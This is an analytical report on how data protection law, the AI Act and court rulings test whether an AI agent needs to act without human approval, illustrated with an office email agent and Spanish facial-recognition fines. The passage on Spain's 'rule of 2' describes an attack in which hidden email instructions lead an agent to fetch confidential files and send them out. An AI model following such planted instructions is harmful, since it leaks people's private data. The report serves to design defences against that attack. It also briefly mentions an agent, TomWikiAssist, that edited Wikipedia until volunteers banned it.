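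SyRI flagged where officials should look for fraud but did not itself stop anyone's benefits. People carried out the investigations, but the court still ruled against the system. An investigator who visits a household can discover whether there is fraud there, but not whether the software had good grounds for picking that household. The choice could matter a great deal, because 19 of the 21 projects that agencies had completed with SyRI or its forerunners by 2014 targeted particular neighbourhoods.

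Approving an agent's replies one at a time has the same weakness. A staff member can see whether each reply is correct, but may never notice that the agent is more generous to people who write fluently, because that requires comparing many replies.

### Facial recognition in Wales and London

Police in England and Wales use live facial recognition to scan the faces of people passing a camera and compare them with a watchlist. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal found the use of this technology proportionate. It still ruled against the force because the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) was deficient and there were no clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras.

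The courts did not return to AI in public decision-making for more than five years, according to *AI and Policing*, a post on the British legal blog Panopticon. The next case concerned the facial recognition policy that London's Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024. Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a community worker, argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The High Court of Justice dismissed their claim in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026).

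The judges found that the policy set clear limits. Officers may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or when they have intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place. They must also assess whether each deployment is proportionate and get senior authorisation for it.

The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality, so the judges did not decide whether a less intrusive method would have found the same people. They also refused to admit expert reports on how far the cameras reached and how well they worked, because the reports did not help settle whether the policy was clear. The same evidence would have been central to a dispute about necessity. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey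 (2026) reported plans for an appeal in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, published on the day of the ruling.

The judges were concerned with arbitrary decisions by police officers, and were satisfied because written rules narrowed the officers' choices. The ruling did not depend on the software's independence. An office could write similar rules for its agent, listing the situations in which the agent may send a reply. Those rules would show that the agent's freedom is limited, but not that the agent needs all the freedom it has.

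Thompson's experience shows how much the timing of a human check matters. In February 2024, before the new policy, the software matched him with a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. They checked the software's result by questioning him in the street. A passenger information unit, by contrast, has to check a match before it alerts the police, so a passenger wrongly flagged by the software may never hear about it. For the email agent, the equivalent choice is between having a person approve a refusal before it goes out and having them correct it after the customer complains.

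### From flagging people to acting on them

In all five cases, people stood between the software's output and any action against the person it had flagged.

| System | What the software produced | What officials then decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air passenger screening | A match with a database or a set criterion | Whether to alert the police or another authority |
| hessenDATA | Links between people, objects and events | Whether to investigate |
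| SyRI | A report of increased fraud risk | Whether to investigate |
| Live facial recognition | A match with a watchlist | Whether to stop the person |

An agent that refuses a refund and sends the customer the refusal both makes a decision and acts on it. The rulings only partly support the argument that if the law requires a person to check a mere match, it must also require one to check an action, because they concern states that searched the data of many people who had done nothing to prompt it. The German court treats an intrusion as more serious when it is covert and when the people affected gave no cause for it, whereas someone who emails an office has started the exchange and expects the office to read the message. The EU court was interpreting a directive that already required human review, and no such directive covers an office's correspondence.

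The argument from suitability also depends on the error rate. Passenger screening needed human review because most matches were wrong. An agent that gets one reply in a thousand wrong helps achieve the office's aim even without a reviewer. The office would then have to justify the lack of review at the necessity and balancing steps.

The German court's remarks about method apply more directly to agents. An agent usually chooses its next step based on what it has just found, so nobody can list the steps beforehand as they could for a simple cross-check. On the court's reasoning, this makes the intrusion more serious even if the agent reads the same files as a simpler program. The deployer can reduce the intrusion by capping the number of steps or requiring approval before the agent opens another database.

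Whether an agent counts as self-learning depends on how its developers built it. An agent whose underlying model never changes may still keep notes on past cases and consult them later. If its notes on earlier refunds lead it to refuse a kind of request it used to grant, its criteria have changed and nobody has reviewed the change. The EU court objected to criteria that change without human review, so its reasoning arguably covers this agent too. The office could meet the objection by having staff approve the notes before the agent uses them.

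Much of the protection in these rulings comes afterwards, from data protection officers, regulators and courts. That can work reasonably well when software only suggests a match, because an official can still discard it, but it helps much less once an agent has done something irreversible.

The EU judges could discuss the error rate of passenger screening only because staff had reviewed the matches and counted the wrong ones. If the office lets its agent send replies without approval, it will also lose its count of the agent's errors, unless staff keep checking a sample of the sent replies.

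## What must an organisation already assess before it deploys an agent?

Courts rule on a system only after somebody has challenged it. The GDPR makes organisations consider necessity earlier, when they write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). From December 2027 the EU's AI Act will also require some deployers to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. Both duties can apply to agents, but neither explicitly requires a deployer to explain why its agent has to act without approval.

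### When an agent needs a DPIA

Article 35 lists three situations that always require a DPIA, as Rijo sets out. The first two are large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of a public place. The third is when an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and uses the results to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank would therefore need a DPIA for an agent that examines applicants' finances and rejects loans.

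In other cases the organisation has to judge for itself whether the risk is high. EU regulators adopted nine criteria for this in 2017:

- scoring or profiling people
- making automated decisions that affect people's legal position or matter about as much
- monitoring people systematically
- handling sensitive or very personal information
- processing data on a large scale
- linking separate datasets
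- using information about vulnerable people, for example children or employees
- applying innovative technology
- keeping people from exercising a right or getting a service

Processing that meets two of the nine criteria usually needs a DPIA, and sometimes meeting one is enough. An office that uses an agent to answer thousands of emails meets two, innovative technology and large-scale processing, so it would usually need a DPIA even if the agent only drafted replies. Only the criterion on automated decisions depends directly on how much the agent does without a person.

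Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), says in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that whether using an agent requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) depends on the processing and the type of agent. The AEPD also says that an organisation that already has a DPIA for the processing should review it when introducing an agent.

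### What goes into a DPIA

In a DPIA, the organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out its measures against those risks.

Agents make the description that Article 35 requires harder to write. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, that future agents may process information in ways their developers did not anticipate, look for new personal information, or reuse information that an organisation collected for another purpose. An organisation can't list every search its agent will make, but it can list everything the agent has permission to do. A complete description would therefore include all these permissions, although Article 35 does not mention them.

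The organisation must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of the people affected "where appropriate". It must review the data protection impact assessment at least when the risk changes. For an agent, the risk could change whenever the organisation connects it to another database or the supplier replaces the underlying model.

An organisation must consult the regulator under Article 36 if high risk remains. The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases. An organisation that skips a required DPIA or consultation risks a fine.

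The organisation's own rating of the remaining risk determines whether it must consult the regulator. If it rates that risk as moderate, it does not have to consult the regulator under this rule, even if the agent has far more autonomy than its task needs.

### The Board's template

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adopted a standard form for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) in March 2026. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) covers necessity in one question and one box. The organisation must evaluate whether the processing is "effective and the least intrusive" for people's rights, and provide evidence and justification. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) adds that the processing should demonstrably work as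 intended, at least to the required level.

This question covers both suitability and necessity. The office would have to show that its agent answers emails well enough and that a less intrusive arrangement would not be enough. The Board mentions evidence about the alternatives and how effectively they would achieve the purpose only as an example of what an organisation might provide. It also doesn't say how closely an alternative has to match the proposal, a point on which the German and Canadian tests differ. An office could answer with test results for its agent and one sentence rejecting staff approval as too slow.

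To assess proportionality, the organisation compares the benefits of the processing with its effects on people's rights. The explainer calls necessity a precondition, so large benefits cannot justify unnecessary processing. The form mentions benefits to the people concerned and to society, while the explainer also includes benefits to the organisation. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether the office may count the staff time it saves.

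The template also separates harm that arises when everything works as designed from harm caused by malfunctions, mistakes or attacks. According to the explainer, organisations should weigh the first kind against the benefits and deal with the second under risk management. An agent's mistakes are hard to classify this way. If the office knows from testing that one reply in a thousand will be wrong, those errors are a predictable result of using the agent. An office that classes them as malfunctions could leave them out of the balancing, even though they may be the main harm the agent does.

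At the end of the assessment, the organisation decides whether to abandon the processing, consult the regulator, proceed as planned or proceed on conditions. The explainer lists failing any required test as a reason to abandon the processing. Formally, this is a gate, but the organisation applies it to itself and may leave its final decision unexplained.

Use of the template is voluntary. The EDPB opened a consultation on it until 9 June 2026, after which national regulators are to adopt the form or align their own with it (*Enhancing compliance and consistency*, 2026). Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, a note written after the consultation closed, reports that the Board was reviewing the responses and would then adopt a final version. As of early December 2026, the Board does not appear to have published one.

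### Spain's guidance and the rule of 2

Of the three regulators, the AEPD comes closest to applying a necessity test to autonomy. It tells organisations to decide the degree of autonomy separately for each kind of processing, and the decision must be "properly justified, evidence-based, and documented". It also points out that using an agent is not a purpose in itself. An office that gave its aim as answering email without staff would be treating the use of an agent as the purpose.

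The AEPD advises organisations to define when an agent needs human approval. One category it suggests is irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletion and sending communications. An office that adopted this suggestion in full would have staff approve every reply. But the AEPD presents approval for irreversible actions as one of many possible measures, and elsewhere it accepts autonomous operation for processing with low impact and low risk.

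The AEPD says approval is effective only if reviewers have the authority to change the outcome, suitable training, enough time for each decision and no pressure to agree with the agent. An office that expects one person to approve a reply every few seconds does not give that person enough time to review effectively.

The guidance also shows how the access an agent needs can change within a single task. An agent checking the grammar of an email doesn't need the recipient's name. To send the email, it needs the name but has no reason to analyse the text. Giving the agent both kinds of access throughout the task gives it more than either step requires.

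The AEPD's "rule of 2", a minimum safeguard adapted from browser security, allows an agent to have at most two of three features: it processes information from uncontrolled sources, it can reach sensitive information, and it acts automatically. If an agent has all three, a stranger can hide instructions in an email, and the agent may follow them by looking up confidential files and sending them out.

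The AEPD illustrates the rule with an agent that replies to email automatically. Applied to the office, it gives these results:

| Design | Reads email from anyone | Can reach sensitive data | Acts without approval | Passes the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent sends replies alone, with access to customer files | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff approve everything the agent does | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
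| Agent acts alone, without access to sensitive data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent acts alone, but only on messages the office has verified as safe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule of 2 is easier to apply than a necessity test because the office does not have to measure how well the alternatives work. It is also stricter in one respect, since the office cannot defend the forbidden combination by showing that nothing less intrusive would achieve its aim. But the rule does not require the office to choose the least intrusive design that passes. An agent that sends replies without staff approval and has no access to sensitive data passes, even if requiring approval would be just as fast. The AEPD describes the rule as a starting point that focuses on cybersecurity.

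### The UK and Irish regulators

The ICO concentrates on what agents may read. Organisations must have a justifiable reason for giving an agent access to personal information, and it is not enough that the information might be useful one day. The ICO also sees a risk that organisations will define their purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. A broad purpose weakens any necessity test, because almost all data is relevant to an aim such as "improving customer service".

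The people and organisations the ICO consulted disagreed about how to limit access. Some wanted deployers to choose at the start what an agent may read for a given purpose, and perhaps allow more access once it had proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents wider access from the start, because context helps them perform better. The ICO does not rule out wide access, but it says compliant agents will depend on tools that manage access effectively, and compares this to the security principle of least privilege.

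The report discusses limits on actions mainly as something deployers can already set, such as letting an agent spend up to a certain amount and requiring it to ask before spending more. The ICO does not say that a deployer must show why a lower limit would have failed. It holds that organisations remain responsible for the data processing because, even when they cannot fully control an agent's behaviour, they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

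Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large technology companies under the GDPR. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, concerns agents that people connect to their email and direct messages. The Commission calls the scale of this access unprecedented. It is also concerned about the people who write to these users, who probably do not know that an agent may be reading their messages.

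Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages they obtained through such agents. The Commission told them this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The Commission's statement covers only model training, so it does not settle when an agent may read private messages to carry out a task. The Commission says it will continue to assess other data protection issues with agents.

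### The AI Act's rights assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). They include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The duty covers high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as a public authority's use of an agent to decide who is eligible for benefits. An agent that answers questions about opening hours would not normally be on that list.

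The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The FRIA concerns Annex III, so the 2027 date applies to it. The amendment also postponed the rules for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, to 2 August 2028.

According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers must complete the assessment before they use the system, update it when circumstances change, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The Commission published the draft template on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, whereas the DPIA template is optional.

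The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), which requires deployers to describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often. They must also identify who is likely to be affected, what harm the system could do, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The list does not include necessity, so a deployer could describe its human oversight accurately without considering whether closer oversight would have worked just as well.

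Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers EU-funded researchers a method for carrying out a FRIA, in a note that is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right. It uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights, so an improvement in one right can't hide serious damage to another.

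### Why use AI at all?

The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how public authorities use surveillance powers. Its Technology Advisory Panel published the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a list of questions about an AI model at each stage from the first idea to the use of its results. The panel wrote it for AI models in general, including those unrelated to surveillance.

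One question is why AI suits the task better than any other automated approach, and in particular why a rules-based approach would not work. If half the office's emails ask about opening hours or the progress of an application, a simple program could recognise those questions and send standard answers. The office would then need an agent only for the other half, and staff might be able to approve all of the agent's replies.

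The aid includes other questions that bear on autonomy, such as whether a person decides if a result should trigger further data collection or another AI tool, and whether an operator can stop the process partway through. The panel also wants human inspection of data to be feasible but minimal, because a reviewer who reads personal information intrudes too. An office that answered these questions would have to compare the intrusion from an unsupervised agent with that from a supervised one.

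The aid cannot serve as a gate in its present form. The panel says that the aid's questions have no right or wrong answers, and that the aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality under the UK's investigatory powers law.

### What these assessments miss

An agent that handles no personal data needs no DPIA. The AEPD excludes such agents from its guidance, giving the example of a team of agents that looks for anomalies in stock market data. If a firm let similar agents trade without approval, they could lose a great deal of its clients' money without processing any personal data. The AI Act could still apply to such an agent, but the deployer might need to carry out a FRIA only if the agent's use counted as high-risk.

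A DPIA also concentrates on the people whose data the organisation processes, while agents can burden other people too. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes an agent called TomWikiAssist that began editing Wikipedia and writing new pages in March 2026. Volunteers quickly identified and banned it, but hundreds of such agents could overwhelm them. The paper also reports that, according to online platforms, an agent can generate 20 times as much web traffic as a person making the same query. A deployer could assess its data processing carefully and still overlook both problems. The ICO's report sets aside some wider harms, including job losses, environmental damage and people's collective loss of power.

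Even when an agent handles personal data, the DPIA assesses the processing, which may change little when the level of autonomy changes. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that takes over travel arrangements from an administrator and uses the same booking services. The AEPD considers the data processing to be the same, so the organisation needs no new legal basis. It still requires a new round of risk management, because the agent changes the nature of the processing. But the organisation can do this without comparing an agent that books trips on its own with one that proposes them for approval.

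Another problem is that an organisation may assess each kind of processing separately, even when one agent takes part in several. If the office's agent answers complaints and also updates customer accounts, both assessments could be sound while neither covers what the agent might do with the two sets of permissions together.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts autonomy directly. It gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The AEPD says a significant effect might be a lasting impact on someone's life, or exclusion or discrimination. Many of an agent's actions fall below that level. For example, emailing a confidential file to the wrong person can do serious damage, but the AEPD treats it as a risk to manage rather than as an automated decision under Article 22.

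### Who has to justify what?

Companies are generally free to do what the law does not forbid, so a private deployer might object that a regulator should have to justify restricting its agent.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* makes a related but narrower argument about websites that block agents acting for their users. It argues that if someone is entitled to use a website, an agent that stays within that person's instructions is exercising the same entitlement, much as a browser does. A website that blocks the agent must therefore identify a concrete risk and address it by the least restrictive means. Safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur can serve as evidence, as can past incidents, but speculation cannot.

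The office could use this argument. Its staff are allowed to read and answer the public's emails, so it might describe the agent as just another way of doing that. A regulator who wanted staff to approve every reply would then have to prove that the agent was dangerous.

The argument is weaker for the office than for someone who sends an agent to a website. The people who wrote to the office did not choose the agent or instruct it, and the paper accepts third parties' privacy as a reason to restrict agents. The paper also relies on the principle that a private body with power over other people's lawful conduct should restrict it no more than necessary. The office also has power over the people who write to it, especially if it decides their refunds or complaints. If the principle applied to the office, the office would have to justify its own choices, although this extends the principle from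 restrictions on conduct to decisions about people.

When personal data is involved, the GDPR already requires private deployers to justify processing it. The EDPB's template lists six legal grounds for processing, and five apply only if the processing is necessary for a purpose such as performing a contract or pursuing a company's legitimate interests. The other is consent, which the office would struggle to rely on for everyone whose data its agent reads, because emails often mention people who have never contacted the office.

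The duty applies even when a company processes data to comply with another law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect children. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a platform may process personal data for this purpose only if the processing is necessary and proportionate, "which is for the controller to demonstrate". Here the controller is the platform, because it decides why and how to process the data.

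The paper focuses on the United States and proposes changes to the law there, so it does not directly contradict these European rules. But its principles would let a website block an untested agent only if there were evidence of a credible risk. Article 35 instead requires a deployer whose processing is likely to be high-risk to assess the agent before using it, even if nobody has yet shown that it is dangerous.

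## What do regulators find when they read the necessity part of an impact assessment?

A regulator may never read a DPIA unless somebody complains. Spain's AEPD read two organisations' assessments after complaints about face recognition at airports and at a football club. It fined both organisations, neither of which had shown that it needed to recognise faces.

### Face recognition at eight airports

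Aena, Spain's 51 percent state-owned airport operator, began testing face recognition in 2019. Passengers could register at a kiosk, which photographed their face and linked it to their identity document and boarding pass. Cameras could then identify them at bag drop, security and the boarding gate. Staff still checked everyone else's documents by hand. More than 62,000 people registered during pilots at Menorca, Barcelona and Madrid, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*. In October 2023 Aena launched the system at eight airports.

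A Barcelona non-profit, Fundación Éticas, and one passenger complained to the AEPD that March. The regulator fined Aena in November 2025. The AEPD's *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2026* (2026), printed in Spain's official gazette, records a fine of 10,043,002 euros for a single breach of Article 35. Enforcement Tracker's *Aena, S.M.E., S.A* ranks it as the largest of the 1,071 Spanish fines in its database. PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures* misstates the fine's amount and legal grounds but describes the AEPD's reasoning in useful detail.

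The AEPD also suspended all of Aena's biometric processing (the use of bodily measurements to identify people) until the company completes a valid DPIA. The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) reports that Aena had already halted the project in June 2024 and deleted the stored data. The order came 17 months after the halt, so its effect was to keep Aena from restarting the system.

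Aena acknowledged in January 2020 that the project involved high-risk processing, and it consulted the AEPD twice that year. The Spanish Eye reports that Aena then failed to correct the shortcomings the regulator had identified. The consultations gave Aena advice but did not block deployment. In the almost six years between the first consultation and the fine, Aena went from pilots at three airports to a service at eight.

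### Why Aena rejected an identity card

The AEPD had suggested that passengers use a contactless national identity card. According to PPC Land, Aena replied that the card would identify people just as well but would not improve passenger flow, which was the point of the project. Biometric Update also lists document scans, QR codes and digital boarding passes as less intrusive methods.

Aena's reply at least addressed the right question, since a card might not work as well as face recognition if it leaves people queuing. But this is a claim about speed, so Aena needed figures for how long a passenger takes at the gate using face recognition, a card or a paper document. It could easily have collected some of them, because it ran face recognition alongside manual checks for years. A short trial of card readers would have supplied the rest.

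The AEPD found that Aena's June 2021 assessment of the Barcelona pilot failed to demonstrate necessity, without having to find that the card would have worked equally well. The EU judges took a similar approach to the farm subsidy rule.

Descriptions of the system's aim also differ. Aena (2025) said the aim was to improve passengers' experience by checking documents faster. The AEPD's *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, which refused a request for the case file, describes a system for greater security, efficiency and effectiveness. An organisation with several aims can reject a card because it is slower and a staffed desk because it is less secure, without showing that its own choice does well on both. An office that wants its email agent to be fast, consistent and cheap could reject every less autonomous alternative in the same way. It can avoid this by writing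 down which aims an alternative has to meet, and how well, before it considers any.

PPC Land reports further faults in the documents. Aena had relied solely on GESTIONA, a tool that the AEPD itself provides, and had not identified which risks still lacked adequate safeguards. It had no proper procedure for reviewing the assessment. The AEPD also found that some documents Aena produced during the investigation differed from those it had used while the system was running. The AEPD found these faults even though Aena had used the regulator's own tool, so filling in the EDPB's new template may not be enough either.

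### Was the breach only formal?

Aena said in its statement that the duty it had allegedly breached was a formal one. It said it had completed impact assessments before each programme began, and that the AEPD merely considered them inadequate. It also said that no data had leaked and that passengers had given informed consent. Aena called the fine disproportionate and said it would challenge it in court.

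According to PPC Land, Aena also argued that each pilot and the later service were separate projects, and that the AEPD should judge each assessment by the standards of its time. The AEPD replied that the purpose and the procedure had been the same throughout.

Aena's description of the breach has some merit. The gazette lists a fine for a defective assessment, but none for harming passengers or lacking a legal ground. In principle, a better assessment could allow the same cameras to return, and Aena says it wants to restart the programme as soon as possible. But the assessment has to explain why the cameras are necessary, and better drafting will not help if Aena can't show why a card would be too slow. According to The Spanish Eye, the AEPD also found that the system itself collected and kept far more information than a manual check, including everything on the identity document and boarding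 pass.

The AEPD held that a valid legal basis for processing, such as consent, does not remove the duty to carry out a DPIA. Passengers who agreed to face recognition could choose only between the two options Aena offered, which did not include a card reader because Aena had decided not to install one.

### Four ways to store a face

In its suggestion, the AEPD compared face recognition with a different technology. At the request of France's regulator, the EDPB compared four versions of face recognition at airports in its *Dictamen 11/2024 sobre el uso del reconocimiento facial* (2024), known in English as Opinion 11/2024. The versions differ in who controls the template, the numerical description of a face that software uses to recognise it.

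| Where the template is | Who controls it | Could the design comply with the GDPR? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the passenger's own device | The passenger | Yes, on conditions |
| In a central database at the airport, encrypted | The passenger, who alone holds the key | Yes, on conditions |
| In a central database at the airport | The airport operator | No |
| In the cloud | The airline or its supplier | No |

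In the first design, the software compares a passenger's face only with that passenger's own template. In the last two, it searches many people's templates, and anyone who breaks into the database may get all of them.

Even the less intrusive designs have to pass the necessity step. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) quotes the Board's condition that there be "no less intrusive alternative solutions that could achieve the same objective as effectively". An airport might meet it by showing that face recognition is faster than having a person compare the names on a boarding pass and an identity document. Chambers also notes that the condition applies even if passengers have explicitly consented.

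The Board's example is fairly favorable to airports, since a camera may well be faster than a person reading two documents. It leaves out the harder comparison between a camera and a card reader. An airport that showed its cameras were faster could still fail because of where it stored the templates. Biometric Update describes Aena's system as storing templates centrally and searching among many people, which is the kind of design the Board rejected.

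The office could compare versions of its email agent in the same way. It would keep the task and the software the same, change only what the agent may do without approval, and ask what each increase in autonomy adds. This comparison would be harder than the Board's because having staff approve replies could slow them a great deal, while moving a template to a passenger's phone need not slow the queue much.

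### A football club's census

In March 2023, FC Barcelona asked its roughly 143,000 members to update their details in what it called a census. Members who did this online had to scan their identity document and take a selfie while moving their head to follow arrows on the screen. Software then compared the two faces. More than 96,000 members used the online process and more than 10,000 updated their details at the club's offices, according to PPC Land. One member complained to the AEPD in April that nobody could finish the online process without providing face data, and the club stopped using it.

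The AEPD fined the club 500,000 euros for breaching Article 35. It published the decision on 4 March 2026, although IUSPORT's *El ilícito uso de la biometría para el censo del FC Barcelona* dates the decision itself to 18 December 2025.

Before launch, the club checked whether the processing was of a kind that always requires a DPIA, then whether it amounted to large-scale monitoring, and then completed a questionnaire about the data, technology and suppliers. It rated 14 of 17 risks as low and the other three as negligible, and concluded that face comparison posed no significant risk.

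The AEPD called the resulting documents "clearly defective". The club had listed names, identity numbers and photographs among the data it would use, but left out the biometric data that the software extracted from the photographs, even though its contract with the software supplier mentioned that data. This omission could easily have affected the ratings, because losing a photograph is less serious than losing data that lets software recognise a face.

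The club reasoned circularly about proportionality. It assumed it would use face matching and then asked whether that use was proportionate. The AEPD objected that the club should have considered alternatives, such as the in-person checks some members were already using.

The club could have asked members who lived nearby to come to its office in Barcelona, or had staff compare the photographs by eye for members who lived too far away to visit. It wanted to verify members remotely because they lived in many different places, but its assessment gave the AEPD no reason to think either alternative would have failed.

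The club's defence relied mainly on the AEPD's earlier guidance. When the club was designing the census, the AEPD treated biometric data that merely confirms a claimed identity as outside the GDPR's special rules for sensitive data. The club argued that the regulator should not apply a later change of view retroactively. It also asked for leniency because it had stopped promptly, cooperated and made no money from the process. The AEPD dropped a separate charge under the rules on sensitive data but upheld the breach of Article 35, because the duty to assess high-risk processing does not depend on whether the data is classed as sensitive.

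The guidance might explain why the club rated the risks so low, but not why it left out the alternatives, which an organisation has to consider in a DPIA whether or not the data is sensitive.

The census also shows that consent can be weak evidence of necessity. The club offered members an optional voice profile. About 75 percent of those who updated their details online accepted it, compared with 160 of 12,249 members (1.3 percent) in the in-person process. The two groups may have differed, since people wary of biometrics had a reason to go to an office. Even so, such a large gap suggests that acceptance depended heavily on how the club presented the option, and neither percentage helps establish whether the club needed voice profiles.

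### Faults that an email agent could repeat

The faults in these assessments do not depend on face recognition. An office could make each of them when it assesses an agent.

| Fault | In the Spanish cases | With an email agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assuming the tool | FC Barcelona started from face matching and assessed only how it would use it | The office assesses how the agent will send replies, but not whether it needs to send them alone |
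| Naming an alternative without testing it | Aena rejected the identity card without adequate evidence about passenger flow | The office rejects staff approval as too slow without timing it |
| Scoring one's own risks low | FC Barcelona rated all 17 risks low or negligible | The office rates wrongly refused refunds as minor because customers can write again |
| Offering consent in place of necessity | Aena pointed to passengers' informed consent | The office puts a notice about the agent on its contact page |
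| Assessing after deciding | Aena adapted its Barcelona assessment in October 2022, four months after the pilots had ended | The office signs a contract for the agent and then starts its DPIA |

Two cases can't show how common these faults are, and the AEPD did not find every fault in both. The last fault makes the others more likely. An organisation that has already bought its kiosks, or connected an agent to its customer records, will lose money if its assessment favours something else, so whoever writes the assessment has a reason to give the alternatives little space.

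A low risk score can do more damage than the other faults because it means the organisation doesn't have to consult the regulator. FC Barcelona's ratings gave it no reason to consult. Aena rated its risks as high and consulted twice, yet its explanation of necessity was still inadequate. Scoring risks honestly can bring an assessment to a regulator's attention, but the organisation still has to make the missing comparison.

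A regulator can detect most of these faults from the documents, such as a DPIA that contains no measurements or is dated after the launch, without knowing whether an alternative would have worked. This makes enforcement practical, but an organisation can correct every visible fault and still reach the wrong answer. For example, the office could time staff approval during its busiest week of the year and record the result accurately. The DPIA would then contain a dated test result, but the office would still not know whether staff can keep up with approvals in an ordinary week.

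### Poor work or bad faith

A regulator does not need to prove bad faith to find a breach of Article 35. The facts of these cases mostly fit poor work rather than an attempt to conceal a system the organisation knew to be unlawful. Aena approached the AEPD on its own initiative, acknowledged the high risk and used the regulator's tool. FC Barcelona had at least some support in the AEPD's guidance for its view of the data, and it stopped after the first complaint.

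Aena's documents are harder to judge. The AEPD found that they differed from the documents in use, but somebody may have revised the old assessments either in a sincere attempt to meet a standard the regulator had explained or to make an earlier decision look better considered. A deployer can prevent this doubt by keeping every dated version of its DPIA and recording who approved each one and what the agent was permitted to do at the time.

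The right remedy depends on why assessors leave out alternatives. A better template or a worked example could help assessors who don't know how to compare them. But if the organisation has already made up its mind, the same template will mainly show assessors what a regulator expects to read.

### Assessments that regulators helped to correct

Regulators can get a bad assessment corrected without imposing a fine. In early 2023 Snap launched My AI, a chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat. That October the UK's ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice because it provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks to users, including children aged 13 to 17. The ICO warned that it might order Snap to stop processing data for the chatbot in the UK until Snap had adequately assessed those risks. Snap revised its data protection impact assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO accepted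 the new version and closed the case without a final order.

The ICO got a better assessment in months, whereas the AEPD took more than two and a half years to go from complaint to fine. But Snap's chatbot was already public while Snap corrected the DPIA, so the assessment did not act as a gate here either. The ICO was also concerned mainly with risks, particularly to children, so its acceptance of the revised DPIA is weaker evidence of what a good necessity assessment looks like.

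Ireland's Data Protection Commission tries to influence the design of a product before it processes anyone's data, and companies take part voluntarily. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers AI supervision from 2021 to 2025 by the unit responsible for multinational technology companies.

Most of these engagements ended in recommendations, according to the *DPC AI Insights Report*, the Data Protection Commission's summary of the findings. The Commission credits its supervision with significant improvements in companies' legal grounds for processing, transparency, data minimisation and protection of children, though this is an assessment of its own work. It also says it is ready to intervene urgently when a company does not address risks satisfactorily.

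Data minimisation comes closest to addressing what an agent should be allowed to read. How much a system may do without human review seems to have received less attention. The Commission's report has about seven pages on legal grounds and about one on automated decision-making.

The AEPD has also accepted biometrics when an organisation justified their use. ECIJA's *New AEPD legal report on the use of biometrics for access control* (2025), a law firm's note, describes a change of approach in July 2025. Until then, the AEPD had tended to treat biometric access control as a likely breach simply because less intrusive methods existed, whether or not they would work as well. In its July report, the AEPD accepted such control for a site it considered essential to public security, but stressed that public buildings do not qualify automatically and that a DPIA must justify the need.

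### What the published cases leave out

The GDPR does not require organisations to publish their DPIAs, so outsiders mostly learn about the ones a regulator has criticised. The Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023) records that Fundación Éticas asked Aena for its assessment in June 2022 under Spain's transparency law and offered to let it remove confidential parts. Éticas later took the matter to the Consejo, the country's transparency council. In 2026 the AEPD refused another applicant's request for the Aena case file, accepting that its release could harm airport security and Aena's commercial interests, and referred the applicant to its published decision.

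Successful assessments are even harder to find. In one AEPD case, an organisation tested face recognition for users of charging points, then dropped it as unviable after starting but not finishing an impact assessment. The assessment may have helped stop an unnecessary system, although the test had been running since January 2023. The public might never have heard of the case without the regulator's investigation.

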